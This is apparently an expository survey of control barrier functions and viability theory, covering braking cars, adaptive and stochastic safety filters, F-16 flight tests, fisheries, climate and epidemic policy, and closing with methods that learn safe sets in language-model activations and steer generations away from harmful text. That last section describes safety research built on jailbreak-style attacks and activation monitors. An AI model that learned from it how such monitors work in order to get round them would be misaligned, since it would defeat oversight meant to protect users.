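With u = 0, x moves towards zero on its own, so doing nothing is safe. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the control, then at x = 2 the state rises at −2 + 4 = 2 per second, and it rises faster the larger x becomes. It therefore grows without limit. Their remedy is to add ∇h·g to the control, which here means u = −x². With h = 2 − x and a disturbance w, this gives

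h′ = x + x⁴ − x²w = x + (x² − w/2)² − w²/4 ≥ x − w²/4.

A disturbance of at most 1 can now push x no higher than 2.25. However, the remedy works only if the control can grow with x².

The bound also requires controls that can push the system back toward the safe set, which the braking car lacks. Suppose its filter uses h = d − v²/10, which assumes a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², but its worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At d = 40 m from the wall and v = 20 m/s, h is zero and the filter commands full braking. The car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(400 − 2·4·40) ≈ 9 m/s.

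During this braking, h falls at 0.2v, which is at most 4 m/s. With α = 2, the formula −δ/α gives a lowest possible h of −2 m, but h is −8 m when the car hits the wall. The formula fails because it assumes that the filter makes h rise in the model whenever h is negative, and the car's h cannot rise even with perfect brakes. Even an h of −2 m at the wall would mean a collision at about 4.5 m/s.

A smaller α helps here because it makes the filter brake earlier. If the driver tries to hold 20 m/s and α is 0.5, the filter starts braking at 80 m. The car with worn brakes still hits the wall, but much more slowly, at about 3 m/s.

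### Planning for the worst case

For a robust control barrier function, some available control must satisfy the barrier condition under every disturbance within stated bounds. If the disturbance lowers h′ by at most δ, the filter can enforce h′ ≥ −αh + δ in the model, which ensures h′ ≥ −αh in reality. For the car, the engineer replaces 5 m/s² with the weakest braking the car might have. If that is 4 m/s², the barrier becomes h = d − v²/8, and a car at 20 m/s must start braking by the time d falls to 50 m, instead of 40 m.

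The engineer has to know the minimum braking deceleration in advance. If ice reduces it to 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking 50 m from the wall still hits it at about 7 m/s. Setting the minimum at 2 m/s² would cover the ice, but the car would then have to keep 100 m from the wall at that speed even on a dry road. In the doctoral thesis *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, Cosner (2025) acknowledges that robust methods often make a machine so cautious that its performance suffers, and proposes using machine learning to reduce the uncertainty, although this may sacrifice the formal guarantee.

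The worst case is easier to find for brakes than for errors in a learned barrier or for people who change their behaviour in response to the filter.

### Adapting to an unknown parameter

Adaptive methods update an estimate of an unknown quantity while the machine runs. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea from stability to safety. Their method can be seen in a boat that must stay between x = −1 and x = 1 in a constant current θ of unknown strength:

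x′ = θ + u,  h = 1 − x².

The controller keeps an estimate of the current and sets u to cancel it. If e is the error in the estimate, the boat drifts at x′ = e. The controller also raises its estimate at the rate 2γx, where γ sets how fast it adapts, so e′ = −2γx. Now consider

H = 1 − x² − e²/(2γ).

The rate of change of H is −2xe + 2xe = 0, so H stays constant. If H starts at zero or above, x² can never exceed 1. A boat that starts at x = 0 with an error of at most 1 therefore stays within its limits if γ is at least 0.5. In general, if the initial error is at most c, γ must be at least c²/(2h), where h is evaluated at the start. The engineer needs a bound on the initial error, and the controller has to adapt faster if the boat starts close to the edge.

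The estimate never has to become correct. In this example, it oscillates around the true current indefinitely while the boat moves back and forth.

However, the method restores the strict requirement that h must not fall, now calculated with the estimated parameters. Relaxing it to h′ ≥ −α(h) is unsafe because the proof depends on H, which is lower than h by an unknown amount. For the boat, Taylor and Ames prove that a controller using the relaxed condition can settle into a cycle that repeatedly leaves the permitted interval.

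The strict condition restricts the system less if h is constant except near the edge of the safe set, where it falls to zero. In a simulation of cruise control with unknown rolling friction, this choice of h let the car drive normally until it approached the minimum following distance of 1.8 seconds.

Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, use a temporary buffer instead. Their controller makes the machine follow a simulated reference model, and the filter keeps that model away from the edge of the safe set by a buffer that depends on the difference between the machine's state and the model's. As the machine learns to follow the model, the buffer shrinks to zero, even if the parameter estimates remain wrong. The method applies only to a restricted class of systems, and the unknown parameters must lie in a known,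 bounded and convex set. Its proof assumes no limit on the strength of the controls. Fisher and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

### Sensor errors, delays and sampling

Kolathaya and Ames mention two failures in earlier applications of barrier functions. Small sensing errors made a vehicle cross the edge of a narrow lane, and delays in sensing and actuation led to collisions between flying robots.

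A measurement-robust barrier function requires the chosen action to be safe for every true state consistent with the measurement. Suppose the car's sensors report a speed of 20 m/s, but the speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s and the distance reading by 1 m. The car could be travelling at 20.5 m/s and need 42 m to stop, so it must start braking when the measured distance is 43 m.

In general, the exact condition is p + q·u ≥ 0, where p and q depend on the state. If the measured state may be off by ε, and p and q change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of state, it is enough that

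p + q·u ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂|u|)

at the measured state. The right-hand side grows with the size of u. If εL₂ is larger than |q|, a stronger action adds more uncertainty than safety, and the condition may have no solution. The engineer needs a bound on ε over all conditions in which the machine will operate. This is difficult for a camera, whose error may suddenly increase in fog or glare.

A delay makes the filter act on an old state. Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and its nominal controller commands it to drive at the wall as fast as the filter allows. With α = 10 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the filter allows 10 m/s until the first new reading arrives, by which time the robot would have travelled 2 m. If the delay is τ, the distance h to the wall obeys h′(t) = −αh(t − τ), and the robot never reaches the wall if ατ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, α can therefore be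 at most about 1.8. The engineer needs to know the longest possible delay, not just the average, because a single late reading can cause a collision.

Even with perfect and immediate readings, a computer holds each control constant until its next update. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, add a correction for this. If the second derivative of h never exceeds M in size between updates Δt apart, then

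h(t + Δt) ≥ h(t) + Δt·h′(t) − ½M(Δt)².

To keep the next h at or above h·e^(−αΔt), the filter therefore requires

h′ ≥ (h·e^(−αΔt) − h)/Δt + ½MΔt.

As Δt shrinks to zero, this becomes the ordinary condition h′ ≥ −αh. For the braking car, whose driver can accelerate at 3 m/s², M is 4.8 m/s², so the last term is 0.24 m/s with ten updates a second and 2.4 m/s with one. At the edge, where h is zero, the condition requires h to rise. The car's brakes cannot achieve this, so the engineer must leave a margin as well as bound M. Liu and colleagues also cover barriers that must be differentiated several times before the control appears, and they tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot.

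### Dynamics that the model leaves out

Brakes take a moment to build up pressure. If the car's braking approaches 5 m/s² with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 44 m instead of 40 m. A model that leaves out this lag underestimates the stopping distance even if its maximum braking is correct.

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, analyse when such an omission is harmless. They divide the full system into slow and fast parts:

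x′ = f(x, z, u),  εz′ = g(z, x, u).

In a robot arm, x contains the joint angles and speeds, and z contains the motor currents. A small ε means the currents respond quickly. The engineer designs the filter as if the currents reached their final values immediately.

Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that the filter can still keep the full system safe under three main conditions. The filter must enforce h′ ≥ −αh + η in the simplified model, with a positive margin η. For any fixed x and u, the fast part must converge exponentially to its final value. ε must be below a threshold that depends on the system. The guarantee covers only starting states with z close enough to its final value, because a large initial difference could push the arm out of its safe set before the currents settle. A smaller ε allows a larger initial difference.

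A simulation of a two-joint arm with five obstacles and limits on its joint angles used ten values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.035. A larger ε means that the part of the system omitted from the model responds more slowly. With the same filter, the arm stayed safe at the small values and violated its limits at the large ones. The engineer therefore needs an upper bound on how slowly the omitted part responds, as well as the model the filter uses.

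The fast part can also be the filter's own computation. A computer can keep improving an approximate answer to the filter's optimization problem while the robot moves, instead of solving the problem completely at every moment. The same theorem applies if the computation converges fast enough. Di Gregorio and colleagues used this method in a simulation of a six-joint industrial arm that avoided four spheres.

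### Noise without an upper limit

Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which has no largest possible value. There is therefore no worst case to plan for, and the guarantee can only be probabilistic.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. By Ville's inequality, if such a quantity is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most W₀/c. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10.

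To apply this to safety, suppose h can never exceed M, and the controller makes the expected next value of h at least γ times its present value, where γ is slightly below 1. For a horizon of K steps, define

W = M/γ^K − h/γ^k

at step k. This is never negative during those steps, its expected value never rises, and it exceeds M/γ^K if the system leaves the safe set. Ville's inequality then gives

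probability of leaving within K steps ≤ 1 − γ^K·h(0)/M.

Suppose a controller runs at 50 steps a second with γ = 0.9999 and starts at the safest possible state, where h = M. The probability of leaving the safe set is at most about 10% over 20 seconds, but the bound rises to over 99% over 1,000 seconds. With γ = 1, the bound would not depend on the number of steps K. But persistent noise rules out γ = 1, because when h is at its maximum, noise can only lower it, so its expected next value is below M.

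The true probability of failure may be far lower than the bound, but if every step carries some minimum risk, no better controller or proof can extend the guarantee indefinitely. If each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a machine running at 50 steps a second has about a 16% chance of failing within an hour (180,000 steps) and about a 99% chance within a day. Reducing the hourly risk to one in a million would require a risk per step of about six in a trillion.

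Cosner derives guarantees of this kind from the connection between barrier functions and supermartingales. These methods replace the bound on the disturbance with assumptions about its probability distribution, which the engineer must know or learn from data. Cosner learned such distributions for several machines, including a drone carrying a hanging load and a walking humanoid robot. But a risk of six in a trillion depends on events too rare to appear in any realistic set of test data.

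### Flight tests on an F-16

In September 2024, a team tested a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights. To their knowledge, nobody had used a controller based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before. Singletary has a commercial interest in the results because he is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety technology for robots.

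The filter used a simplified model with eight state variables: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor (the acceleration the pilot feels, measured in g). The model treated the aircraft as a point mass, ignored wind, and set the angle between the nose and the oncoming air to zero. It also assumed that the roll rate and load factor approached their commanded values smoothly, without overshooting.

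The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. As in the backup-controller method, h was the smallest safety margin along a simulation of this turn. The filter blended the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup,  with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows the backup manoeuvre. Unlike the backup filters described earlier, this filter does not need the gradient of h, which takes a lot of computation.

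The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. One of these was a geofence, an invisible boundary around closed airspace.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed within limits, with mild oscillation |
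| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Stayed outside the closed airspace |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a shallow dive | Stayed within limits until the pilot took over and ended the test |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Respected the fence and floor, but slightly exceeded the load factor limit |

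In the geofence test, the filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence. It then cancelled most of the pilot's roll commands, with λ close to 1. In another test with all three limits, it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, returned control when the pilot turned away, and intervened again when he came back. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot kept some control.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but they count tests in which the load factor exceeded its limit as successes. The filter enforced that limit by capping the commanded load factor at 4 g. In the model, this guarantees that the actual load factor also stays below 4 g, because the model cannot overshoot. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and it did overshoot. The researchers say they could prevent this with a lower cap or a more detailed model.

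The oscillation near the altitude floor occurred instead because the pilot kept pushing down and the filter kept pushing back, which made λ fluctuate. Giving the pilot less authority near the floor would have reduced the oscillation, but the team had prioritized pilot control. The filter also started to act quite far above the floor, which the researchers describe as conservative. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the filter could not prevent because its model left out changes in airspeed.

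The flights show that a simplified model can be good enough to hold altitude and position limits against a hostile pilot. But 14 tests without a breach of those limits are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests were a random sample of future flights, the failure rate could be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. A human pilot flew every test, so the results also don't show how the filter would handle an AI pilot, a use that Singletary and colleagues also present.

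They had earlier used the same kind of filter on a quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to stay inside a box-shaped region outdoors. The backup manoeuvre brought it to a stop inside the box. In one flight, with a human pilot giving the commands, the quadrotor stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a vertical geofence. Their summary doesn't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the flight shows that the method can work at high speed but not how reliably.

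## Viability of fisheries, climate and economies

A fisheries manager who sets catch limits also has to keep a system out of forbidden states, but knows far less about the fish than an engineer knows about an aircraft. The manager has to act early because a fleet takes years to shrink. Ecologists and economists have applied Aubin's viability theory to problems like this since the 1990s.

### Acceptable futures instead of the best one

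Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A Viability Analysis for a Bio-Economic Model*, ask which fishing plans keep both the fish and the fleet going, with every year counting equally. The usual economic method instead looks for the plan with the highest total profit, counting future profits for less at some yearly discount rate. Béné and colleagues point out that this plan depends on the discount rate, which is rather arbitrary, and that it may close the fishery for a while, leaving boat owners with costs and no income. If the fish multiply more slowly than the discount rate, the most profitable plan can even be to catch them all and invest the money elsewhere, as Colin Clark showed in 1973. A manager can still look for the most profitable plan among those that keep both the fish and the fleet going.

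Optimizing climate policy requires a single measure of welfare that puts a price on human lives and weighs one generation against another. In *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues (1999) consider it unrealistic to expect governments to agree on such a measure before they negotiate. They point out that governments usually agree on limits instead, as they did for ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", or accepting any option that is good enough.

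### A fishery with a minimum catch

Let x be the stock of fish as a fraction of the most the sea can support, and c the yearly catch. A standard model is

x′ = r·x(1 − x) − c,

where r is the growth rate. The fleet must catch at least 0.16 a year to stay in business, and stocks below 0.1 are forbidden.

A small stock grows slowly because few fish are breeding, and a large stock grows slowly because food runs short. With r = 1, growth peaks at 0.25 a year when x is 0.5. Growth equals the minimum catch at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, and between those values the stock can support the minimum catch and still grow. Above 0.8, the stock shrinks under the minimum catch, but only towards 0.8. The viability kernel therefore contains every stock from 0.2 upwards.

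Stocks between 0.1 and 0.2 are permitted but cannot be kept above 0.1. A stock of 0.15, for example, grows by about 0.13 a year while the fleet removes at least 0.16. As the stock shrinks, its growth slows further, and it reaches 0.1 after about a year.

With h = x − 0.2, the barrier condition becomes a rule for setting quotas:

c ≤ x(1 − x) + α(x − 0.2).

If α is 0.5, the fleet may catch at most 0.26 a year from a stock of 0.3, but only 0.16 from a stock of 0.2.

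The kernel depends strongly on the growth rate.

| Growth rate r | Smallest stock in the kernel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Below 0.64 | None, because the kernel is empty |

At a growth rate of r = 0.64, half of all possible stock levels are viable, but at any lower rate none are, because no stock level produces enough growth to replace the minimum catch.

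### Fleets that shrink slowly

Béné and colleagues add the fleet to the state. Their second state variable is the fishing effort e, roughly the number of boats at work, and the manager controls only how fast it changes. The sector must never run at a loss. In units that make the price of fish, the catch per unit of effort and the sea's capacity all equal to 1, this means

e·x − k·e − C ≥ 0,

where k is the cost per unit of effort and C is a fixed cost.

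The stock stays constant when e = r(1 − x), so the steady profit is r(1 − x)(x − k) − C. This is largest when x is halfway between k and 1, which gives a minimum growth rate for any profitable steady state:

r ≥ 4C/(1 − k)².

With k = 0.2 and C = 0.1, for example, r must be at least 0.625. Béné and colleagues show that the kernel is empty below this minimum. If the fish grow fast or the fleet is too small to harm them, every permitted state is viable and the fishery needs no regulation.

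In between, part of the kernel's edge is a curve of states from which the fishery can barely reach a profitable steady state by shrinking its fleet as fast as possible. This curve corresponds to the car's stopping distance. If a manager waits for the first loss before cutting the fleet, the fishery has crossed the curve by then.

Crossing the curve need not close a fishery for good, since many survive a few years of losses. Béné and colleagues therefore calculate the shortest total time that the fishery must spend making a loss. The fishery can recover if this time is finite; otherwise the stock falls below its minimum and the fishery closes permanently. The simpler fishery can also recover if its minimum catch can be relaxed. With r = 1, closing it for about four months lets a stock of 0.15 grow back to 0.2.

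Phosphorus washing in from farmland can turn a clear lake murky, and some lakes stay murky after the inflow drops. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, uses viability theory to compare states by the cost of restoring the lake after a disturbance, such as a sudden rise in phosphorus. If the lake is still in the viability kernel after the disturbance, restoration costs nothing and resilience is infinite. If no policy could restore it, resilience is zero. Two states in the same kernel can therefore have very different resilience.

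### Tolerable windows for the climate

In the tolerable windows approach, researchers set limits on climate change and on the cost of preventing it, then work backwards to find which emissions would meet all of them. Petschel-Held and colleagues describe the version that the German Advisory Council on Global Change prepared for the first UN climate conference in 1995.

The council took the highest global mean temperature of the recent warm periods between ice ages, 16.1 °C, and added half a degree, which gave a ceiling 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. The council also limited warming to 0.2 °C per decade, and to less within a degree of the ceiling. It judged that faster warming would cost more than 4–5% of economic output. West Germany had been transferring about that share to East Germany each year, which had brought the country to the limit of what it could afford.

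The climate model has three equations:

F′ = E,
C′ = BF + βE − σ(C − C₁),
T′ = μ·ln(C/C₁) − α(T − T₁).

The control E is the yearly emission of carbon dioxide. F is the total emitted so far, C is the concentration in the air, T is the temperature, and C₁ and T₁ are the pre-industrial values of C and T. The terms with σ and α pull the concentration and temperature back towards those values, and the term BF is the part of the emissions that the oceans never absorb.

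With these limits, the model allowed about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon after 1995, less than half of the estimated fossil fuel resources. Most of it could be used only in later centuries. On a smooth path, only about 370 billion tonnes could be used by 2050.

Petschel-Held and colleagues also assumed that emissions could change by at most 2% a year. If emissions kept growing at that rate, the world could wait about 15 years before it had to start cutting them, and then it would have to cut by 2% every year for a long time. Emissions did grow at about that rate until 2010 and kept rising afterwards, so by this calculation the world missed the deadline.

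With the limit on warming tightened to 0.1 °C per decade, no emissions path starting from the climate of 1995 satisfied all the constraints. In the model, the 1995 climate was within this limit, warming at about 0.07 °C per decade. But even with immediate emissions cuts of 2% a year, the rate would pass 0.1 °C per decade after about seven years.

### Planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries are a better-known set of limits. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009 for nine features of the Earth system, including the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer. They called the region inside the boundaries "a safe operating space for humanity". The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that the world had crossed seven of the nine, most recently the one for ocean acidification. It had not crossed those for ozone and airborne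 particles.

The safe operating space is a permitted set. Its limits are estimates of where the risk of large or irreversible change begins to rise, and they were set without computing whether any policy could keep the world inside them. Knowing that seven limits have been crossed therefore doesn't tell us whether the world can return to the set. Even if none had been crossed, the world might not be able to stay inside it.

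Limits chosen one at a time can also exclude acceptable futures. In the tolerable windows model, carbon dioxide concentration has to settle at 429 parts per million or less, but it can temporarily reach 460 without breaking either temperature limit, because temperature responds slowly. A fixed ceiling of 429 would rule out paths with this temporary rise.

### Finer classes of states

Heitzig and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, divide states more finely, according to what happens without management. If an unmanaged fleet catches 0.2 a year and r = 1, any stock above about 0.28 persists without management. The table applies their main classes to this fishery, counting closure, if possible, as undesirable.

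| Class | What can happen from there | Stocks in the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays desirable without management | Above 0.28 |
| Glade | Management can reach a shelter without an undesirable period | 0.2 to 0.28 |
| Lake | Management can keep the system desirable, but can reach a shelter only through an undesirable period | Exactly 0.2, if closure is possible |
| Backwater | Management can keep the system desirable but can never reach a shelter | Exactly 0.2, if closure is impossible |
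| Eddy | The system can return to desirable states repeatedly but can never stay | None |
| Abyss | The system eventually becomes undesirable for good | 0.1 to 0.2, if closure is impossible |
| Trench | The system is already undesirable and can't recover | Below 0.1, if closure is impossible |

The first four classes together make up the viability kernel. The kernel doesn't distinguish a shelter from a lake, although a lake is safe only as long as management never fails. In a lake, people must choose between avoiding any bad period now and eventually reaching a state that needs no management. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* expresses these classes in terms of viability kernels, so that Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm can compute them for small models.

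### Interest rates

Central banks often have a target range for inflation. Krawczyk and Kim (2009), in *Satisficing Solutions to a Monetary Policy Problem*, look for interest rates that keep an economy within acceptable bounds, instead of the single path that minimizes a weighted sum of deviations from targets.

Such a bank has to act early. Suppose inflation must stay below 3% and is rising by one percentage point a year, and the bank needs at least a year to bring that rise steadily to zero. By the same formula as the car's stopping distance, inflation will climb another half a point before it levels off, so the bank has to start by the time inflation reaches 2.5%.

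In a discussion paper for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, Krawczyk argued that satisficing is more robust than optimization to model errors and unexpected shocks. It also suits goals a bank has defined only loosely and usually leaves policymakers several acceptable options.

### Capping an epidemic

In an epidemic, the control is how strongly a government restricts contact between people. Ames, Molnár and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Active Interventions for COVID-19 Mitigation*, applied a control barrier function to the standard model of infection,

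I′ = β(1 − u)·S·I/N − γI,

where I is the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the population. The constants β and γ are the rates of transmission and recovery. The control u runs from 0 for no restrictions to 1 for complete isolation.

To keep I below a cap M, take h = M − I and require h′ ≥ −γh. Substituting the model and rearranging gives

u ≥ 1 − (γ/β)·(N/S)·(M/I).

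Suppose each case initially infects 2.5 others, so that β/γ = 2.5, and almost everyone is susceptible. Restrictions then start when infections reach 40% of the cap. They must cut transmission by 20% when infections reach half the cap, and by 60% at the cap, where each case infects one other person.

Reported cases lag behind infections, and Ames and colleagues estimated the lag in the United States at about 10 days. If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in that time, so a policy based on reported cases would act far too late. Ames and colleagues therefore used the model to predict the current number of infections and applied the rule to the prediction. In simulation this kept infections below a cap of 200,000, but the guarantee holds only if the predictions are accurate.

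Ames and colleagues' model fitted the data about equally well with an effective population anywhere from 7.5 million to 330 million. They used the lowest value, and in their simulation the country could lift all restrictions by mid-July 2020. With the other parameters unchanged, the highest value would make the restrictions last at least 44 times as long. They acknowledge that the model was too simple for this purpose. In a larger model they also used, keeping hospital patients and deaths within limits required some restrictions for longer.

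In *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics*, Samadi (2026) adds safety margins for uncertain parameters and measurements in a network of places, each with its own cap on infections. One margin is constant, and the other varies with the number of infections because relative errors are larger when there are few cases. In simulation, the varying margin kept infections further below the cap but required stricter measures. The ordinary barrier function was enough when the uncertainty was low.

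### Objections and replies

The growth law of a fish stock is much less certain than the dynamics of a car. A manager who believes the growth rate r is 1 might hold the stock at 0.2 with a catch of 0.16. If r is really 0.9, the stock falls to 0.1 in less than three years. A robust kernel covers every growth rate the manager considers possible. If r lies between 0.9 and 1, the kernel starts at a stock of 0.23. If r could be as low as 0.6, the kernel is empty and the manager gets no guidance from the theory.

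Stochastic viability requires a system to meet its constraints with a given probability rather than with certainty. If r has a 90% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0.6, a stock of 0.2 or more has a 90% chance of satisfying both requirements. In more realistic models, growth varies from year to year and researchers estimate the probability by simulation. Doyen (2023), in *Economics of Biodiversity*, lists applications of viability methods to mixed fisheries in the Bay of Biscay, coastal fishing in French Guiana, and farmland birds.

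Someone also has to choose the thresholds. The German council based its ceiling partly on a principle it called "Preservation of Creation", which is a moral judgement. Petschel-Held and colleagues accept that science cannot make such judgements alone and leave them to negotiation. The IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, describes the approach as asking people how much climate change they would accept and how much they would pay to prevent it. This makes the judgements explicit but doesn't resolve disagreements about them.

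Economists can object that a sharp threshold makes little sense if damage increases gradually. Warming of 2.01 °C is hardly worse than 1.99 °C, yet a 2 °C limit rules out the first and allows the second, regardless of the difference in cost. Petschel-Held and colleagues concede that fixed limits fit standard cost-benefit analysis only if damage rises extremely steeply at the threshold. They defend the limits as closer to how governments decide, and note that a cost that rises smoothly around the threshold could replace them.

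The hardest objection to answer is that nobody controls the whole system. If the stock is in the kernel, some combination of catches would preserve the fish, but each boat owner may still gain by catching more. One reply is to treat everyone outside the agreement as a disturbance, but this can easily empty the kernel. If outsiders can take 0.1 a year from the fishery with r = 1, the total catch may reach 0.26 even when members take only their minimum of 0.16. The stock never grows by more than 0.25 a year, so no starting stock is safe. These models also ignore that people may change their behaviour because they anticipate the rule.

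### Use in real policy

No government seems to have set fishing quotas, interest rates or lockdowns from a computed viability kernel. European fisheries management comes closest. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on catches, generally considers a management plan precautionary if in simulations the stock has at most a 5% chance of falling below its limit in any year. This criterion is a form of stochastic viability for the fish, though it doesn't require the fleet to remain profitable.

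Governments adopted the climate threshold without the rest of the method. The European Union endorsed a 2 °C limit in 1996, the year after the German council's advice, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below that level. But the agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target and doesn't require the combined targets to keep warming below the limit.

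## Safe sets in the activations of language models

The operator of a language model can read and change every activation, whereas a fisheries manager can only estimate how many fish there are. However, harm is a property of the text a model produces, and nobody has a formula for which activations lead to harmful text, so researchers learn the forbidden set from examples.

### Text generation as a dynamical system

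A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, each layer computes 1,536 activations per token.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, describe this process as a dynamical system. The state x is the list of activations for the latest token at one layer, here the twentieth. Each new token is one time step. The control u is a vector that a program adds to the activations before the remaining layers do their work:

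xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ + uₜ).

The function f covers everything the model does between one token and the next. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most likely token, which removes any randomness.

Other researchers treat the layers as the time steps. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common steering methods act as proportional controllers. These methods measure the gap between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and push the activations in proportion to it. Such a controller never fully removes a persistent error, so Nguyen and colleagues add terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Their method aims at a target and does not define a safe set.

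In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) distinguish steering, which pushes activations in a promising direction, from control, which guarantees that they end up in a specified region. The methods below all specify such a region, but most do not guarantee that the activations reach it.

### The proposed safe sets

LiSeCo has the simplest safe set. At each layer, a weighted sum of the activations, w·x, estimates a property of the text such as its toxicity. If the user sets only an upper limit c, the allowed activations form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The smallest correction to activations outside it takes them straight to the boundary:

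u = −(w·x − c)·w/|w|².

The correction has the same geometry as the formula for the nearest safe action. It makes w·x exactly equal to c, so the guarantee about that layer's activations is complete.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, combine many half-spaces into a polytope, a region with flat sides. Their method, SaP, first converts the activations into a list of features z. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) summarizes SaP as classifying a sample as safe only if φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every side k. SaP learns the weights φₖ and the limits ξₖ. The training texts were labeled only as safe or unsafe, yet Chen and colleagues found that different sides detected different kinds of harm. SaP approximates the nearest safe activations through repeated small adjustments.

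CBF-LLM, by Miyaoka and Inoue, applies a barrier function to the choice of tokens. Karnik and Bansal describe it as constraining next-token probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives the text so far a safety margin of 0.4, and the margin may fall by at most half per token. The program then rules out every token that would bring the margin below 0.2. The advantage is that the classifier evaluates the same text the user sees. However, a later version solves an optimization problem while the model writes, which can slow generation considerably.

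*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) again works with the activations, but uses neural networks to learn boundaries that can be curved. Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, instead predicts where the text is heading.

| Method | Safe set | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | Half-space, or a band between two flat boundaries, at each chosen layer | Exact formula |
| SaP | Polytope in features computed from the activations | Repeated small adjustments |
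| CBF-LLM | Texts that a classifier rates as safe | Changes the next token's probabilities |
| BarrierSteer | Activations for which several neural networks all output at least zero | Formula, at most once per token |
| BRT-Align | Activations from which the model, left alone, is predicted to stay inoffensive | Best of a random sample of vectors |

### How BarrierSteer works

Tran and colleagues first collect a model's responses to harmful requests. A classifier labels each whole response safe or unsafe, and every token in it gets that label. For Qwen2-1.5B, 320 harmful behaviours and nine attack methods produced about 2.3 million safe examples and 0.4 million unsafe ones.

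When an unsafe response begins with harmless words, the activations for those words are still labeled "unsafe". Tran and colleagues defend this by arguing that a token's activations also reflect the request and all the preceding text. The label then roughly indicates where the text is heading, but it does not show at which token the response became harmful.

They train four networks, h₁ to h₄, with a loss that adds up

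- over safe activations, max(0, −hₖ(x)) for each network k,
- over unsafe activations, max(0, smallest hₖ(x) + ε).

The loss is zero if all four networks output at least zero on every safe example and at least one outputs −ε or less on each unsafe example. A soft minimum then combines the four networks into a single function h. Unlike the loss for learned barriers in robotics, this loss has no term for how h changes over time.

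To apply the barrier condition, Tran and colleagues assume the simplest possible dynamics, x′ = u, in which the control sets the activations' rate of change directly. The model's own movement since the last token, v = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, plays the part of the nominal controller. The filter looks for the u closest to v that satisfies ∇h·u + αh ≥ 0. With q = ∇h, the corrected activations are

xₜ − (αh + q·v)·q/|q|²

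if the expression in brackets is negative. Otherwise they stay as they are.

For example, suppose q has length 1, the boundary is flat, and α is 0.1. If the latest token lowered h from 1 to −2, then q·v is −3 and the bracket is −3.2, so the correction raises h by 3.2, to 1.2. But if h was −2 at both the previous and latest tokens, q·v is zero and the correction raises h only to −1.8. The filter therefore undoes the latest movement towards danger, but reduces an existing violation slowly.

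A larger α makes this filter stronger, whereas it made the car's filter brake later. This is because BarrierSteer acts only when one of the networks outputs a negative value. When h is negative, the condition h′ ≥ −αh requires h to rise, and a larger α requires it to rise faster.

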